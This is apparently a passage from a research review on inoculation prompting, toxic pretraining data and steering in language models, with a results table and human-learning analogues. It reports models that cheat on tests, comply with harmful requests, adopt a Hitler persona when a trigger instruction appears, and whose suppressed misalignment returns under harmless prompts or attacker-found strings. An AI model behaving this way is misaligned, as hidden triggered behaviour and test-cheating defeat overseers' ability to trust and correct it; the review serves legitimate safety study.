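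Inoculated models can become more willing to misbehave on request. Wichers and colleagues found this in two of the six models they tested. One of the two cheated more than an ordinary fine-tuned model when a user told it to cheat, and it also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests.

Harmless prompts can also bring the bad behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" request. The trained model then gave misaligned answers when given instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

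In another test, the training data included 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time when the instruction was absent, but the nine successfully inoculated models gave it almost every time when the instruction was present. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", sometimes had this effect. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, so these results show that this can happen, but not that it usually does.

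Anthropic's training method may partly explain its better results. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it wrote itself after reading the request, so the request already accounts for them. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by having GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong trivia answers and training it on them. When the prompt included the training instruction again, 11.6% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Training on written reasoning also helped. But MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the inoculation prompt, so their 75% to 90% figure doesn't show how the models would behave if someone typed it.

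Researchers tried two fixes for this problem in 2026. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the request only to the bad examples and pairs the good examples with other instructions, including some that forbid the behaviour. This mix encourages the model to respond to what the request means. Africa and Holmes replaced the English request with an invented token. They trained the model to associate the token with the bad behaviour, then deleted the token before the model was used. In their test on reckless sports advice, typing the English request brought back misaligned answers 32% of the time in a Qwen model trained by the first method and 0.1% of the time in one trained with the invented token.

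The invented token didn't prevent models from agreeing with wrong answers or writing abusive replies. It also hides bad behaviour without removing it. Attackers with full access to the model could find strange strings of text that brought much of the behaviour back in one model and some of it in another, though not in Qwen. Africa and Holmes also tested a method that confines the bad behaviour to separate parameters and then deletes those parameters. This method let less bad behaviour through than the token did, but two of the three models also kept less of what they were supposed to learn.

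### Why a request might work better than a warning

Inoculation looks a little like the warnings that failed in Enkhbayar's and Penman's experiments, because both add words about the bad behaviour to the training data. Penman's notices failed, probably because they appeared with every invented document, so they didn't help the model predict anything. An inoculation prompt often appears with every example too, so why should it work?

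The likely reason is that the request changes the model's prediction before training starts. A request for code that passes only one test makes such code much more likely, whereas a statement that a novelist is fictional doesn't help a model predict which prize she won. Training pushes up a token in proportion to one minus its probability. If the request raises a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.8, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.2, and the model learns much less from the example.

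If this explanation is right, the requests that work best should be those the model already obeys. Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly a request produced the behaviour beforehand, the better it later prevented it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Irrelevant requests, such as one to avoid the programming language C#, worked much less well. Tan and colleagues taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish.

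There are exceptions. Wichers and colleagues' requests to cheat worked on Qwen-2-7B even though they had not made it cheat before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that requests for misaligned behaviour often fail to produce it before training, perhaps because the model refuses. Africa and Holmes cite a study that attributes some of the benefit to using any fixed prompt during training and removing it afterwards.

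The position of the warning or prompt also matters. Enkhbayar's models learned to write the warnings as part of the answer. An inoculation prompt comes before the answer, and Tan and colleagues calculated the loss only on the answer, so the model was never trained to write the prompt.

The contrast is weaker than it appears because the experiments measured different things. Enkhbayar counted how often models wrote insecure code. Tan's inoculated models also kept writing insecure code without the request, as did models trained on the educational data. Inoculation prevented bad conduct from spreading to other behaviour, but Enkhbayar didn't measure that spread. Wichers and colleagues did reduce the specific fault, by using requests that described it exactly. To compare the methods, a researcher could train copies of one model on the same insecure code, with either a warning in the answer, a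 warning in the prompt or a request in the prompt, and then measure both how often each copy writes insecure code and how far bad conduct spreads to other behaviour.

### Toxic text in pretraining

Unlike fine-tuning data, pretraining data is too large for a developer to check by hand, and developers usually filter out abusive text automatically. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that they should keep some of it. They pretrained small models, with about a billion parameters, on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

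One of these was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text as it writes. The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and models trained on data with 10%. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a lower loss on ordinary text means the model still writes well.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
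|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Training on 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic but the treated models less toxic. The model trained on 4chan text was less toxic with weak steering than the clean model was with strong steering, and it also wrote better. The benefit of steering began to shrink once 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

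Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model which sees little toxic text represents it in much the same way as unrelated things. They measure this overlap, or entanglement, as:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

v_i is the unit vector that represents feature i in the model's internal activity. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless feature, steering 10 units away from toxicity also shifts the harmless feature by 8 units, compared with 4 units if the entanglement is 0.4. In a tiny artificial model, features that became more common in the training data also became less entangled. The researchers didn't measure entanglement in the larger models, but toxic text was easier to identify from the internal activity of the one trained on 4chan.

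The result is promising for steering and DPO, but supervised fine-tuning benefited little. Strong steering also made the model's ordinary writing noticeably worse, and more so after training on 4chan. The 4chan models trained on more text, and 4chan differs from clean web pages in much more than toxicity, so adding the same amount of text from a polite forum would have been a useful comparison. It is less clear whether training on 4chan improved resistance to attack. With strong steering, adversarial prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, but with 200 prompts that difference could be chance.

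The case for filtering is strongest when the developer can't control what happens after pretraining. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can leave out the steering and get the more toxic model. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that heavy filtering produced the models that wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising it. That weakness matters for a chatbot that has to notice abuse, but it matters less when the filtered text contains knowledge a model never needs, such as how to make a biological weapon.

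A different concern is that text about badly behaved AI might teach a model that this is how an AI is expected to act. Tice and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI to the pretraining data made the models behave worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and some of the difference remained after later training. These results support filtering out text about misaligned AI, but they also suggest that developers can improve behavior considerably by adding better examples.

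### What people learn from bad conduct

The classroom studies provide little evidence on this question because they measured skill and knowledge, and a pupil who copies Maya's reasoning is mistaken rather than badly behaved. Barbieri and Silla found that pupils who studied errors didn't adopt them, but nobody tested whether those pupils became more careless in other subjects, which would be the closest parallel to emergent misalignment.

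The firefighter study by Joung and colleagues (2006), which Keith and Frese describe, is somewhat more relevant because it concerned safety. But the trainees knew that the stories of a commander's errors were meant as warnings, and getting better at spotting problems in a scenario isn't the same as acting safely at a fire.

In an experiment published in 1965, Bandura showed nursery-school children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Children who saw the adult punished copied the attacks less than the others did. But when the experimenter offered all the children rewards for copying what they had seen, the difference disappeared. Seeing the punishment had affected what the children did without preventing them from learning how to do it. Inoculated models similarly behave well until a prompt brings the bad behaviour back.

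Explicit disapproval may not always prevent imitation in people either. In programmes such as Scared Straight, young people at risk of offending visit prisons, where inmates describe the consequences of crime and serve as clear examples of what not to do. A Cochrane review of randomised trials (Petrosino et al., 2013) found that participants went on to commit more crime than those left alone. The trials don't show why, and imitation is only one possible explanation.
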